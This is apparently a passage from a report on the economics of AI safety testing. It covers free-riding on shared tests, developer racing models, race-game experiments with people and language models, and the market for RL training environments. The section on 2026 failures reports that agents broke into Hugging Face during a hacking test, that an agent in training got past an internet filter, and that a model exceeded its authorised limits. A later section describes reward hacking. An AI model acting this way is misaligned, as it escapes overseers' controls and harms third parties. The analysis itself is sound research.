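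Tsoy says the model also does not cover catastrophes. It deals with everyday errors, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, which happen in proportion to how much people use the chatbot and cost little compared with a client's profits. The model's solution depends on both assumptions. A disaster might happen once, bankrupt the client and mostly hurt people who had never used the chatbot, whose losses the model does not count.

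### When spending buys private and shared benefits together

A safety test can produce both a private return and a benefit to others. Cornes and Sandler (1984) analysed such purchases in *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods*. They preferred the term "easy riding" to "free-riding" because people usually contribute too little to a shared good rather than nothing. In their model, buyers keep buying until the price equals the combined value to them of the private and shared benefits.

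Suppose each unit of spending in the four-developer model also earns the developer that spends it 0.5, perhaps from extra sales, so the unit's net cost is 0.5 instead of 1. A developer acting alone stops when 1/√X = 0.5, at X = 4. The four together would stop when 4/√X = 0.5, at X = 64, and the best total for everyone is where 8/√X = 0.5, at X = 256.

The private gain raises developers' spending from 1 to 4, but the optimum also rises, from 64 to 256. Developers still spend one sixty-fourth of the optimum and one sixteenth of what they would choose together. Cornes and Sandler use a ratio of this kind as an index of easy riding, and here it stays the same.

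The private gain might instead be large at first and then run out. A developer's first tests probably catch embarrassing faults that customers would soon notice, while its later tests look for rarer dangers that few customers will meet. Suppose each developer recovers the full cost of its first 16 units and nothing after that. All four spend 16, because it costs them nothing overall. The total is 64, which is also the best total for everyone, so there is no shortfall.

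| Private gain from a developer's own spending | Total when each decides alone | Total when the four decide together | Best total for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 16 | 64 |
| 0.5 on every unit | 4 | 64 | 256 |
| Full cost of its first 4 units, then nothing | 16 | 16 | 64 |
| Full cost of its first 16 units, then nothing | 64 | 64 | 64 |

In the third row, private returns have closed the gap from free-riding, but the gap from outside harm is as wide as before. Developers recover their full spending in both the third and fourth rows. Company accounts showing that safety testing pays for itself could therefore come from an industry that tests enough or from one that does a quarter of the testing it should.

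Cornes and Sandler also showed that when private and shared benefits make each other more valuable, a contributor may respond to other people's contributions by giving more. They applied this to NATO. Nuclear weapons deterred attacks on every ally at once, so an ally could spend less when others spent more. After NATO adopted a strategy of flexible response, which Cornes and Sandler date to 1973, an ally needed its own conventional forces to make use of the shared deterrent. The theory predicted that allies would then cut their budgets less in response to each other's spending, or even raise them. Sandler and Murdoch tested this prediction on nine allies and found strong support for it.

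The skill that Cohen and Levinthal describe could work the same way. Suppose a developer that spends x on safety testing can use a fraction x/(1 + x) of what its rivals spend. A developer that spends one unit can use half of its rivals' spending, and one that spends three units can use three-quarters. As before, each developer gains twice the square root of its effective testing.

A developer with no rivals would spend 1. With three identical rivals, each developer spends about 1.17, because there is now something to learn from the others, and the total is about 4.7. When developers could use half of each other's spending without any effort, the total was only 1.6. The need for skill greatly weakens free-riding, though the four would still choose a total of about 17.6 if they decided together. It is uncertain how much skill developers need, and running a published test with clear instructions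 may take very little.

### What failures cost developers in 2026

Several failures in 2026 were expensive for the developers responsible. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents (AI models that act on a computer without step-by-step instructions) attacked and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were taking part in a test of their hacking ability, and about 700 of some 1,200 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

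OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is adjusted according to how its attempts score. Axios reported a two-week pause in the training that prepared OpenAI's latest models for release (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026). OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

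A second pause followed in September, after an agent in training got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India (September 2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, reported that OpenAI stopped that run and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press (September 2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

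Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

Anthropic had similar trouble. Its Claude models breached three organizations during cybersecurity tests that the company had set up wrongly, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside testing of its models' hacking ability and had paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks. Anthropic trains its models in these environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic graders.

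A delayed release can cost a developer far more than a safety test. Suppose a new model would add 4 billion dollars a year to a developer's revenue. A two-week delay would cost about 150 million dollars in sales, enough to pay for fifteen tests at 10 million dollars each. Developers that expect such losses have a strong private reason to find faults early.

But it is hard to say how much of the loss better testing would have prevented. The Hugging Face attack and the Anthropic breaches happened during tests, so the developers needed better containment, and more tests run the same way would have created more chances for an escape. The shelved release was different because OpenAI lost its October launch when its tests successfully found a fault. Finding it also avoided whatever harm the fault would have caused after release, but nobody can observe that harm.

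Customers don't seem to have left in large numbers. *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, in The Business Times (August 2026), gave OpenAI's annualized revenue a month after the attack. The higher figure in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, by Axios (September 2026), came from unnamed sources, and the two reports may not measure quite the same thing. OpenAI began releasing a new flagship model between the two reports, which could have hidden some lost sales. Even so, the visible harm to OpenAI came from delays it imposed on itself, not from lost customers.

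These are also a few well-known cases at two companies. They show that a serious failure can be costly to a developer, but they don't show how much one more unit of testing would be worth, which determines how much a developer spends.

### When an alarming result is good publicity

Some safety evaluations bring developers publicity worth at least what the tests cost. A finding that a model could help plan a cyberattack is also evidence to customers and investors that the model is very capable. Leicht thinks tests that found worrying signs of planning and scheming helped OpenAI's claim to be approaching human-level AI. Developers can encourage such publicity by choosing which testers get access to a model and which results to feature in the documents they publish when they release it.

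The reward depends on what a test measures. Leicht separates tests of capability (what a model can do) from tests of propensity (what it tends to do). Propensity results are harder to turn into publicity, because a headline about a model deceiving its users draws almost as much attention if it did so in 1% of trials as in 50%. Developers therefore gain little from working out carefully which figure is right, although the difference matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to use the model.

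This private return could therefore raise total spending on safety evaluation while drawing money towards dramatic demonstrations. Leicht also warns that it damages trust in the results, because people start to see them as advertising. He bases this on observing the industry and offers no figures. This private return also does not explain the tests on GPT-6.1 Astra well, because most businesses do not want to buy a model that ignores the limits of its authority.

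### The advantage of not knowing

A bad result can also leave a developer worse off than if it had never run the test. Wagner (2004), an American law professor, argues in *Commons Ignorance* that companies often choose not to learn about the harm they do to health and the environment, because the research costs money and mostly brings bad news.

Part of her argument comes from Mary Lyndon's earlier analysis of safety research on chemicals. Tests are expensive and seldom settle whether a chemical is safe. Customers can't easily check or compare companies' safety claims, so good results win few sales. A finding that a chemical causes cancer in rats damages its reputation immediately, even if its effect on people is uncertain, while a chemical that passes the test may still cause cancer in people or some other disease.

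Wagner adds that the law can discourage testing. Injured people usually have to prove that a company's product caused their injury, and the company's own research may be the best evidence they could get, so a company that does no research leaves them with less evidence. Regulators may also respond to an honest report with fines and new restrictions. She points to the result in the American chemicals market, where in 1984 more than 38,000 toxic substances in commercial use, about 80% of the total, had no toxicity tests.

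The private return on a safety test can be negative. Suppose a test costs 1 million dollars and there is a 10% chance that the model has a certain fault. If the test finds the fault, the developer must spend 30 million dollars on repairs and delay. If the developer doesn't test, a fault has a 20% chance of causing harm that people trace back to the developer, which would cost it 100 million dollars, so the expected loss from an untested fault is 20 million dollars.

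Without the test, the developer expects to lose 10% of 20% of 100 million dollars, or 2 million. With it, the developer expects to lose 4 million, made up of 1 million for the test and 10% of 30 million for repairs. Skipping the test is therefore cheaper by 2 million dollars. If the chance of traceable harm rises from 20% to 50%, the expected loss without the test is 5 million and testing becomes worthwhile. The developer could also run the test and ignore the result, but a court might then punish it more severely for having known.

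Doing little safety testing doesn't always protect a company from lawsuits for long. Wagner describes the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device whose maker went bankrupt because of injury claims after its own scientists had complained about the lack of safety testing. Merrell Dow did little testing of its drug Bendectin and lost early lawsuits partly for that reason, although later research found that the drug probably caused few birth defects or none. Good tests would have been worth a great deal to Merrell Dow. But Wagner thinks that resisting research worked for many manufacturers for a long time.

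AI developers differ from chemical companies in ways that weaken her argument. They often publish alarming results about their own models, while chemical companies rarely do this with their products. One reason may be that such results used to have few consequences for developers. When Leicht wrote, no government required a model to pass particular evaluations before release, and developers regularly released models despite worrying findings. A developer can also often retrain a model or add a filter, whereas a chemical company can't change what its product does to the body.

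The events of 2026 have given developers more to lose from bad test results. OpenAI lost a launch because of what its tests found, and Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (September 2026) that a senator had begun to investigate the company. If developers come to expect a delay or an investigation after every bad result, they will be more tempted not to look for faults. OpenAI still tested GPT-6.1 Astra, presumably because it expected to lose more by unknowingly releasing a faulty model.

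That expectation is reasonable when harm appears quickly and is easy to trace, as it was at Hugging Face. It is less reasonable when a model helps a criminal write a better fraudulent email or find a weakness in a hospital's network. The victim may never learn that an AI model was involved, let alone which one, so a developer that never tested for such help may never have to pay for the damage.

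## The racing view: speed and outside harm matter more than free-riding

A developer that spends a month testing a finished model gives its rivals a month to release theirs. On the racing view, developers test too little mainly because they can lose the lead by delaying a release, and because most of the harm from a dangerous model falls on other people. Neither reason depends on rivals learning from the tests, so the shortfall would remain even if every developer kept its tests and results secret.

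### What a lead is worth

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives an early mathematical version of this argument. In its model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the others, where e, or enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

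When no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to the team, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal at s = μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, teams choose full safety.

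The table applies their formulas with μ = 2 and gives the chance of disaster.

| Enmity (e) | Teams | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows its own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them both make disaster more likely in the model. Knowing more about capabilities also makes it more likely, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners. No team in the model can learn from another's safety work, so free-riding on tests does not affect these figures.

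That race has a finish line and a single winner, which may not describe companies that release a new model every few months. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argued that a race needs neither. Companies may race indefinitely to stay ahead, and a lead brings ordinary commercial rewards. An early company can win customers who then find it costly to switch, and can secure scarce chips, data and researchers before its rivals do. Careful development costs money and puts these rewards at risk.

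Askell and colleagues at OpenAI also expected customers to struggle to judge how safe a complex model is, which weakens the market incentive to be careful. They argued that companies have too little reason to prevent harm to outsiders, such as injuries to pedestrians from a car with faulty brakes. They concluded that many AI companies would prefer everyone to be careful, but that each company loses by being careful alone.

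They assumed at least a moderate advantage to moving first, and admitted that it may not exist. Late entrants can learn about the market from the leader and free-ride on its research, and some studies find that these benefits often outweigh the advantages of being first. A developer that gains more by following has less reason to race and more reason to let others go first and pay for the research.

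Let r be the profit a developer loses to rivals when one more unit of testing delays its release. The developer now stops testing when b₁ = c + r instead of the earlier b₁ = c. The developers as a group still stop when b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ = c, because profit that moves between them is not a loss to the group. A developer acting alone therefore stops too soon, even if b₂ to bₙ are all zero.

The next table adds the loss from delay to the case of four developers that learn nothing from each other's testing and so cannot free-ride.

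| Profit lost to rivals per unit of testing (r) | Total when each decides alone | Total when the four decide together | Best total for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 4 | 16 |

If all four delay equally, nobody loses the lead. With r = 1, each keeps 1 after costs if they decide together but only 0.75 if they decide separately. Outside harm causes the gap between 4 and 16, so ending the race would not close it.

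### Releasing too early, or waiting for a rival

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) combines racing and free-riding in one economic model. Two companies each have an AI model that may be unsafe. In the first of two periods, a company can release its model or hold it back and test it. Releasing it reveals whether it is safe, and the company can withdraw an unsafe model before the second period. Testing never flags a safe model as unsafe, but it catches an unsafe one only some of the time, and the results stay private. Testing is free but delays release.

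They begin with a single developer, which shows the effect of outside harm without a race. Suppose a safe model earns the developer 1 in each period and is worth another 1 to customers. An unsafe model does damage of 10, of which the developer pays 1. Assume that tests catch every unsafe model. By their formulas, the developer releases immediately without testing if the chance that the model is unsafe is below 50%. Immediate release is best for everyone only if that chance is below 17%.

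With two companies, delay is costly because the company that releases first keeps more than half of the market in the second period, even if its rival then enters. The companies' models also tend to be safe or unsafe together because developers build them in similar ways, so one company's release gives the other evidence about its own model.

The table shows profits in millions of dollars for two cases. In both, the two models are either both safe or both unsafe. A company selling alone earns $100 million per period if its model is safe and loses $100 million if it is unsafe. If both companies sell, they split the profit or loss.

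| | Accurate tests, large lead | Weaker tests, small lead |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the models are unsafe | 55% | 60% |
| Chance that testing catches an unsafe model | 100% | 75% |
| Market share kept by a company that releases first | 80% | 60% |
| Profit of each if both wait and test | 22.5 | 6.9 |
| Profit of each if both release early | 17.5 | 10 |
| Profit of a company that releases early alone | 26 | 4 |
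| Profit of a company that waits while the other releases | 9 | 16 |

In the case with accurate tests, each company earns more by releasing early, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release early and earn 17.5 million each, though each could have earned 22.5 million if both had waited. Neither uses the test, even though it is free and perfect. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

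With weaker tests and a smaller lead, waiting pays more whatever the rival does, because a company that waits can watch what happens to its rival's customers and learn for free whether its own model is safe. Both companies therefore wait and earn 6.9 million each, although they would earn 10 million each if both released early. This is free-riding on a rival's release rather than on its laboratory tests, which are private by assumption. It also has the opposite effect to the one the free-riding view describes, because each company holds its model back for more testing.

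For the general case, Choi and colleagues assume that an unsafe model costs a company selling alone as much per period as a safe one earns it, and that both periods count equally. Below a 50% chance of danger, both companies release at once, which maximizes their joint profit. Above 50%, they find three regimes. If the first company to release keeps 80% of the market, their formulas put premature release between 50% and about 62%. Between 62% and 73%, too few companies release early. Above 73%, neither company releases early, which is also best for the two of them together. The problems in the first two regimes appear only for some combinations of test accuracy and similarity between the models. The thresholds look high because the companies have only modest losses at stake. If an unsafe release cost nine times what a safe one earned, immediate release would lose money on average, ignoring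 later periods, at any chance of danger above 10%.

A larger first-mover advantage widens the range in which companies race. Greater similarity between their models also tends to encourage racing, because it makes it more likely that both are safe and will compete in the second period, when an early lead helps. If the two models' risks were independent in the case with accurate tests, the race would no longer be inevitable. Each company would wait or release depending on which it expected the other to do. Choi and colleagues attribute the outcome in which both release to fear of missing out.

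A company can free-ride on a rival's release only if the models are similar, tests are weak and the lead is small. When a company learns more from its own tests than from its rival's experience, it gains nothing by watching, and an early release by the rival makes it more eager to release too. Better laboratory tests therefore remove the reason to free-ride on releases, but they don't reliably prevent racing. When the two models' risks are unrelated, a company may also wait because it will have the market to itself if the rival's model fails and leaves the market.

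"Too few" releases here means too few for the companies' own profits. Choi and colleagues show that when the damage to society is large, it is usually best for everyone if neither company releases early. Companies that wait for each other then protect the public, whatever their motives.

### Racing towards a shared catastrophe

An unsafe model might do so much damage that it ruins every developer, including those that did not build it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that fear of such a disaster does not slow the race. A developer deciding whether to wait expects its rival to go ahead anyway, and a catastrophe would hurt it equally whichever of them caused it. The loss therefore cancels out when the developer compares waiting with going ahead, so only the prize for winning affects the decision. In Tan's model, a larger catastrophe even widens the range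 of conditions in which developers go ahead although they expect to lose on average. The argument assumes that the winner takes nearly everything and that the rival will not stop.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar result in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* when there are many competitors. In their model, companies divide limited resources between speed, which raises the chance of being first to human-level AI, and safety, which lowers the chance of disaster. Each company expects to gain from the resulting AI if the number of companies is below a critical level, but above that level they race even though they expect the AI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would reach a company whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate"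 and hope to win.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that dividing the same total resources among more companies moves spending from safety to speed and makes disaster more likely. This differs from the earlier result that adding developers leaves total testing unchanged, because in their model each newcomer makes winning harder, which gives every company a stronger reason to hurry.

Tan's conclusion depends on restraint being useless, but restraint is useful in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). In its model, two companies continuously choose how fast to improve their AI, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate that neither controls. A disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible when the more advanced company gets ahead of safety knowledge, and becomes more likely as the gap grows. Each company can see how advanced the other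 is and respond.

If the danger is low, the companies race. If it is high, the company in front waits for safety knowledge or its rival to catch up, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. At levels in between, either pattern can last. In the simplest version, the danger is the same however far the companies are ahead of safety knowledge. If racing makes both companies' profits grow by 10% a year, and safety knowledge advances at half the maximum speed of AI development, slowing to that pace lowers their growth by 5 percentage points. Both are better off slowing down only if racing carries more than a 5% annual risk of disaster. The companies ignore the harm a disaster would do to others, so they might both race at a 4% annual risk that the public would not accept.

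The main difference between Tan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's is whether one developer's pause makes a disaster less likely. A pause lowers the risk if the danger comes from the most advanced AI system and the leading developer pauses, but it does little if a rival is about to release something equally dangerous.

Neither model estimates how much of the hurry comes from competition for the lead, but Gan (2026) attempts to in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In Gan's model, three developers choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable, during a period in which AI increasingly does its own research. Competing developers get through this period in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule chosen to maximise their combined gains.

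Gan divides the difference into two parts, the contest and the hazard externality. The contest is the incentive to beat rivals to a commercial prize. The hazard externality arises because a catastrophe destroys every developer's stake, while each developer counts only its own. With three equal developers, each ignores two-thirds of the industry's loss from its own speed.

At the speed the developers choose, one more month of delay would lower the total hazard, a measure of accumulated catastrophe risk, by 8.3 percentage points. A developer that ignored the contest, counted a third of the danger and discounted future profits by 0.25% a month would slow down whenever a month's delay lowered the hazard by more than 0.75 points. The contest must therefore account for the difference of about 7.5 points.

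This is an inference, not a measurement. Gan assumes that competing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that share. The 18 months and the assumed 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are based on judgement.

The split also depends on which of the two causes is removed first. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, removing the contest first closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between competing developers and the common rule. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65% of the gap. If the chance is 25%, removing the contest closes 69% of the gap when done first and about 19% when done second, an average of 44%.

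The hazard externality resembles free-riding because a developer that slows down protects its rivals' stakes and they give nothing in return. At the lower level of danger, then, Gan's figures make the race for the lead slightly less important than a shared benefit, although that benefit comes from restraint rather than from test results. Neither part includes harm to outsiders, because Gan's common rule covers only the developers' own stakes.

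In this model, slowing down reduces risk much more than devoting more computing power to safety at the same pace. If every developer devoted 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. The common rule on speed would reduce it to about 4%. Gan expects the White House Accord of September 2026 to leave the race as fast as before because it audits safety but does not limit speed.

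Racing may also be weaker than all these models assume, because safety does not always slow a company down. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, point out that customers are unlikely to buy a self-driving car that performs well but isn't safe. Where customers want both safety and performance, a developer that skips tests falls behind.

### People and language models in a race game

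Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half.

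Unsafe choices also earned more points right away. Two safe players earned 1 point each in a round, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. When the choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two players split the 100 points if they were level.

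Only winners, including players who tied, could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. These rules determine the average earnings of players who never changed their choice.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Always unsafe against always safe | Always safe against always unsafe |
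|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At the two higher risks, both players do far better if both are safe, but each has a strong incentive to make an unsafe choice. In a nine-round game, a player who makes a single unsafe choice against an always-safe opponent wins the whole prize. At a maximum risk of 90%, that choice carries only a 10% chance of a setback, so the player can expect about 99 points instead of 59.

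Players often chose Unsafe at every level of risk, including 90%. The researchers had predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. Median rates of unsafe choices differed more between the 10% group and the other two, but that difference was also not significant once the researchers analysed later rounds alongside the history of each game. Players' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices.

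Players' choices varied with their rivals' behaviour. Among players who were level with their rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players who were behind tended to choose Unsafe more than players who were ahead, and those who chose Unsafe at the start tended to choose it more often later. These results come from 338 people and 2,888 decisions, but the researchers looked for them only after their original predictions had failed.

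The game shows that people will take risks to keep up even when they have nothing to learn from each other's caution, so free-riding cannot explain this risk-taking. It doesn't show how much competition adds to the risk-taking, because every player had a rival. It also doesn't test the effect of outside harm, since only the players were at risk. The players were also individuals risking small sums, while a company has lawyers, customers and a reputation to protect.

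In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, put language models in the same game, with the same payoffs and risk levels, and added races with three to five players. They first checked whether each of the seven models understood the game. A model could often recite the rules correctly and still lose track of who was ahead or miscalculate the expected payoff. Giving a model correct arithmetic, or changing its answer format, could change its later choices even though the rules were the same.

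The models followed different strategies. Some made unsafe choices at similar overall rates but responded differently to risk, to their rival's last move and to being behind. In the larger races, adding players did not steadily raise or lower the rate of unsafe choices.

Payoffs also changed with the number of players, which makes races of different sizes hard to compare. Under the study's formula, players who all choose Safe each earn 1 point per round in a two-player race but lose 0.2 points per round in a five-player race. The researchers treat their findings as exploratory and warn against using them to measure how safe a model is. The findings are also weak evidence about AI companies, because people still make those companies' decisions.

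### How to tell racing from free-riding

Racing and free-riding could each explain rushed or skipped tests, as well as public calls for common rules. Fudenberg and Koh describe how Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for developers to slow down, and how the heads of several other companies soon supported him. A developer caught in a race would want a rule that slowed its rivals too, while one paying for tests that its rivals use would want a rule that made them pay. Critics suspect another motive, which is to protect established companies from newcomers.

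The table sets out observations on which the explanations differ.

| What happens | If developers free-ride on each other's tests | If they race | If they ignore outside harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival publishes a useful safety test or result | They do less testing of their own | Little change | Little change |
| The closest rival falls far behind | Little change | They test for longer before release | Little change |
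| A test would cause no delay | They still avoid paying for it if rivals might | They run it | They skip it if only outsiders are at risk |

The best way to look for free-riding is to check whether developers test less after a rival publishes its test results. In the four-developer model, each developer spends 1 on testing when it learns nothing from the others and 0.25 when it can use all of their testing. If developers kept testing for the same danger just as much after a rival published, they would be getting little from each other's tests, and free-riding could not explain much of the shortfall.

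A fall in testing would be harder to interpret, because developers might only have stopped duplicating work. It also would not rule out a race. If delay costs each developer 1 per unit of testing, the same openness cuts its spending from 0.25 to about 0.06. The response to openness therefore shows whether free-riding is possible, but not whether racing is also reducing total testing.

Detecting racing requires a case where the value of being first changes while the openness of tests stays the same. If a leading developer tested for longer when its closest competitor suffered a long delay, racing would be the natural explanation. Company policies that make safety commitments depend on rivals' conduct also fit racing, whereas a free-riding developer would tend to test less when its rivals tested more.

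A company's reaction to a rival's early release can also help show whether it is racing or free-riding. Choi and colleagues' model implies that a racing company follows quickly, while one that free-rides on others' releases waits to see what goes wrong. But a company might follow quickly only because the rival's release reassured it about its own model, so an observer would need to know whether it had shortened its tests.

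The kind of information developers share also matters. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about rivals' capabilities makes a race more dangerous. Later work by Emery-Xu and colleagues, cited by Jensen and colleagues, found that revealing capabilities reduces risk except when rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees victory. Fudenberg and Koh found that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival notices. In Gan's model, if all developers immediately published their capability research, none could get ahead and they would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan adds that real publication is slower and less complete, and helps foreign rivals.

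A developer that publishes a safety test with its model's score also reveals its progress. If its rivals then tested less, they might be free-riding on the test or hurrying because the score showed that they were behind. A test published without scores, or by an institute that builds no models, would give clearer evidence about free-riding.

Researchers could also compare different kinds of testing at the same company. Between releases, a company can write tests of whether models help with cyberattacks, and rivals can copy those tests. The final checks on a new model delay its release, and their results are less informative about other companies' models. Free-riding would be the likelier cause of undertesting if companies neglected writing tests but checked new models thoroughly, whereas racing would be likelier if they wrote plenty of tests but rushed the final checks.

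## Do capability benchmarks repay the developer that funds them?

The free-riding view rests on the assumption that developers will pay for capability benchmarks without outside help. If a developer can't earn back what it spends on a coding benchmark, developers have as much reason to neglect capability benchmarks as safety tests. A benchmark can repay its sponsor by helping to improve the sponsor's model or by advertising it. Both returns shrink when rivals get the same benefit, or when models become too good for the benchmark to tell them apart.

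### How a benchmark becomes a training signal

Developers first use benchmarks to choose between versions of a model. A developer might train two versions on different mixtures of data, run a coding benchmark on both, keep the higher scorer, then change something else and compare again. Repeating this to raise the score on a chosen test is called hill-climbing. Staff use the scores to decide which version to keep, but the model is never trained on the benchmark's tasks.

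A training signal is test feedback that the developer uses directly to adjust the model. For the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and the start-ups that supply them. They describe training tasks that, like benchmark tasks, have a prompt that sets a goal and a grader that checks whether the model reached it. The model works on the task inside a reinforcement learning (RL) environment, such as a code repository, an imitation spreadsheet program or a clone of a holiday-rental website.

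A developer can turn a benchmark into a training signal in five steps:

1. Staff look at the benchmark tasks the model fails and work out which skill it lacks.
2. They build or buy many similar tasks with automatic graders.
3. The model attempts each task many times.
4. The grader scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to repeat what worked.
5. Staff run the original benchmark again to see whether the skill carries over to tasks the model has not practised.

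The fourth step only works if the attempts have different results. If 3 of 64 attempts to fix a bug succeed, the algorithm can compare them with the 61 failures. If every attempt fails, it has nothing to learn from. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2% or 3% of the time. Developers might drop a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

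*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) argues that any task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough to optimise for. Leading evaluation software, such as Harbor, is also used for training.

Developers can also make training tasks from public code almost automatically. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, describe how the SWE-rebench project started with 450,000 proposed changes to open-source software and selected those that fixed a described problem and came with tests. It then ran the tests before and after each change, keeping the change only if at least one test failed beforehand, every failing test passed afterwards, and nothing else broke. This left 21,336 tasks, from fewer than 5% of the original changes. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken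 from the code-hosting site GitHub.

Every developer can use public code, so an advantage has to come from tasks that rivals don't have. Kourabi and Patel believe buyers are acquiring failed start-ups just for their private code.

A higher score doesn't always mean a better product. Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might look up a later version of the code that already contains the fix. In a medical example from Kapoor and colleagues, a model that always guesses does better on multiple-choice questions than one that admits uncertainty, but is worse at helping doctors make decisions.

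### What developers pay for training tasks

In September 2025 The Information, a news site, reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments during the following year. Many of the prices that Barber and Denain collected come from companies that sell environments and may benefit from quoting high prices. Mechanize, which estimated the computing cost in the table below, also sells environments. Kourabi and Patel's figure is an estimate by analysts at SemiAnalysis, a research firm.

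| Item | Amount | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| One training task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | A seller; a researcher at a newer AI company confirmed the main range |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel's estimate |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | One interviewee |
| One supplier's contract | $300,000 to $500,000 | A researcher at a newer AI company |
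| One supplier's contract, per quarter | Often $1 million or more | A seller |
| Exclusive rather than shared access | 4 to 5 times the price | Two sellers, independently |
| Computing used to train on one task | About $2,400 | Mechanize's estimate |
| Anthropic's environments for one year | Over $1 billion | Reported plan |
| OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2026 | About $19 billion | Projection |

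At $2,000 a task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks. Mechanize estimates that training on them would use another $1.2 billion of computing. Developers can spread the cost of some purchases over several models. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought copies of hundreds of websites, and that a buyer pays for a copy once and reuses it to train later models.

The price of exclusive access is the best evidence of how much developers value keeping tasks from rivals. Suppose a task costs $1,000 if the seller may also sell it to other developers and $5,000 if it may not. A developer that pays the higher price must value keeping the task from its rivals at $4,000 or more, even if the extra money only replaces the seller's lost sales. According to Kourabi and Patel, most suppliers keep their environments private and sell them under exclusive contracts, although one company, Prime Intellect,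 publishes its own.

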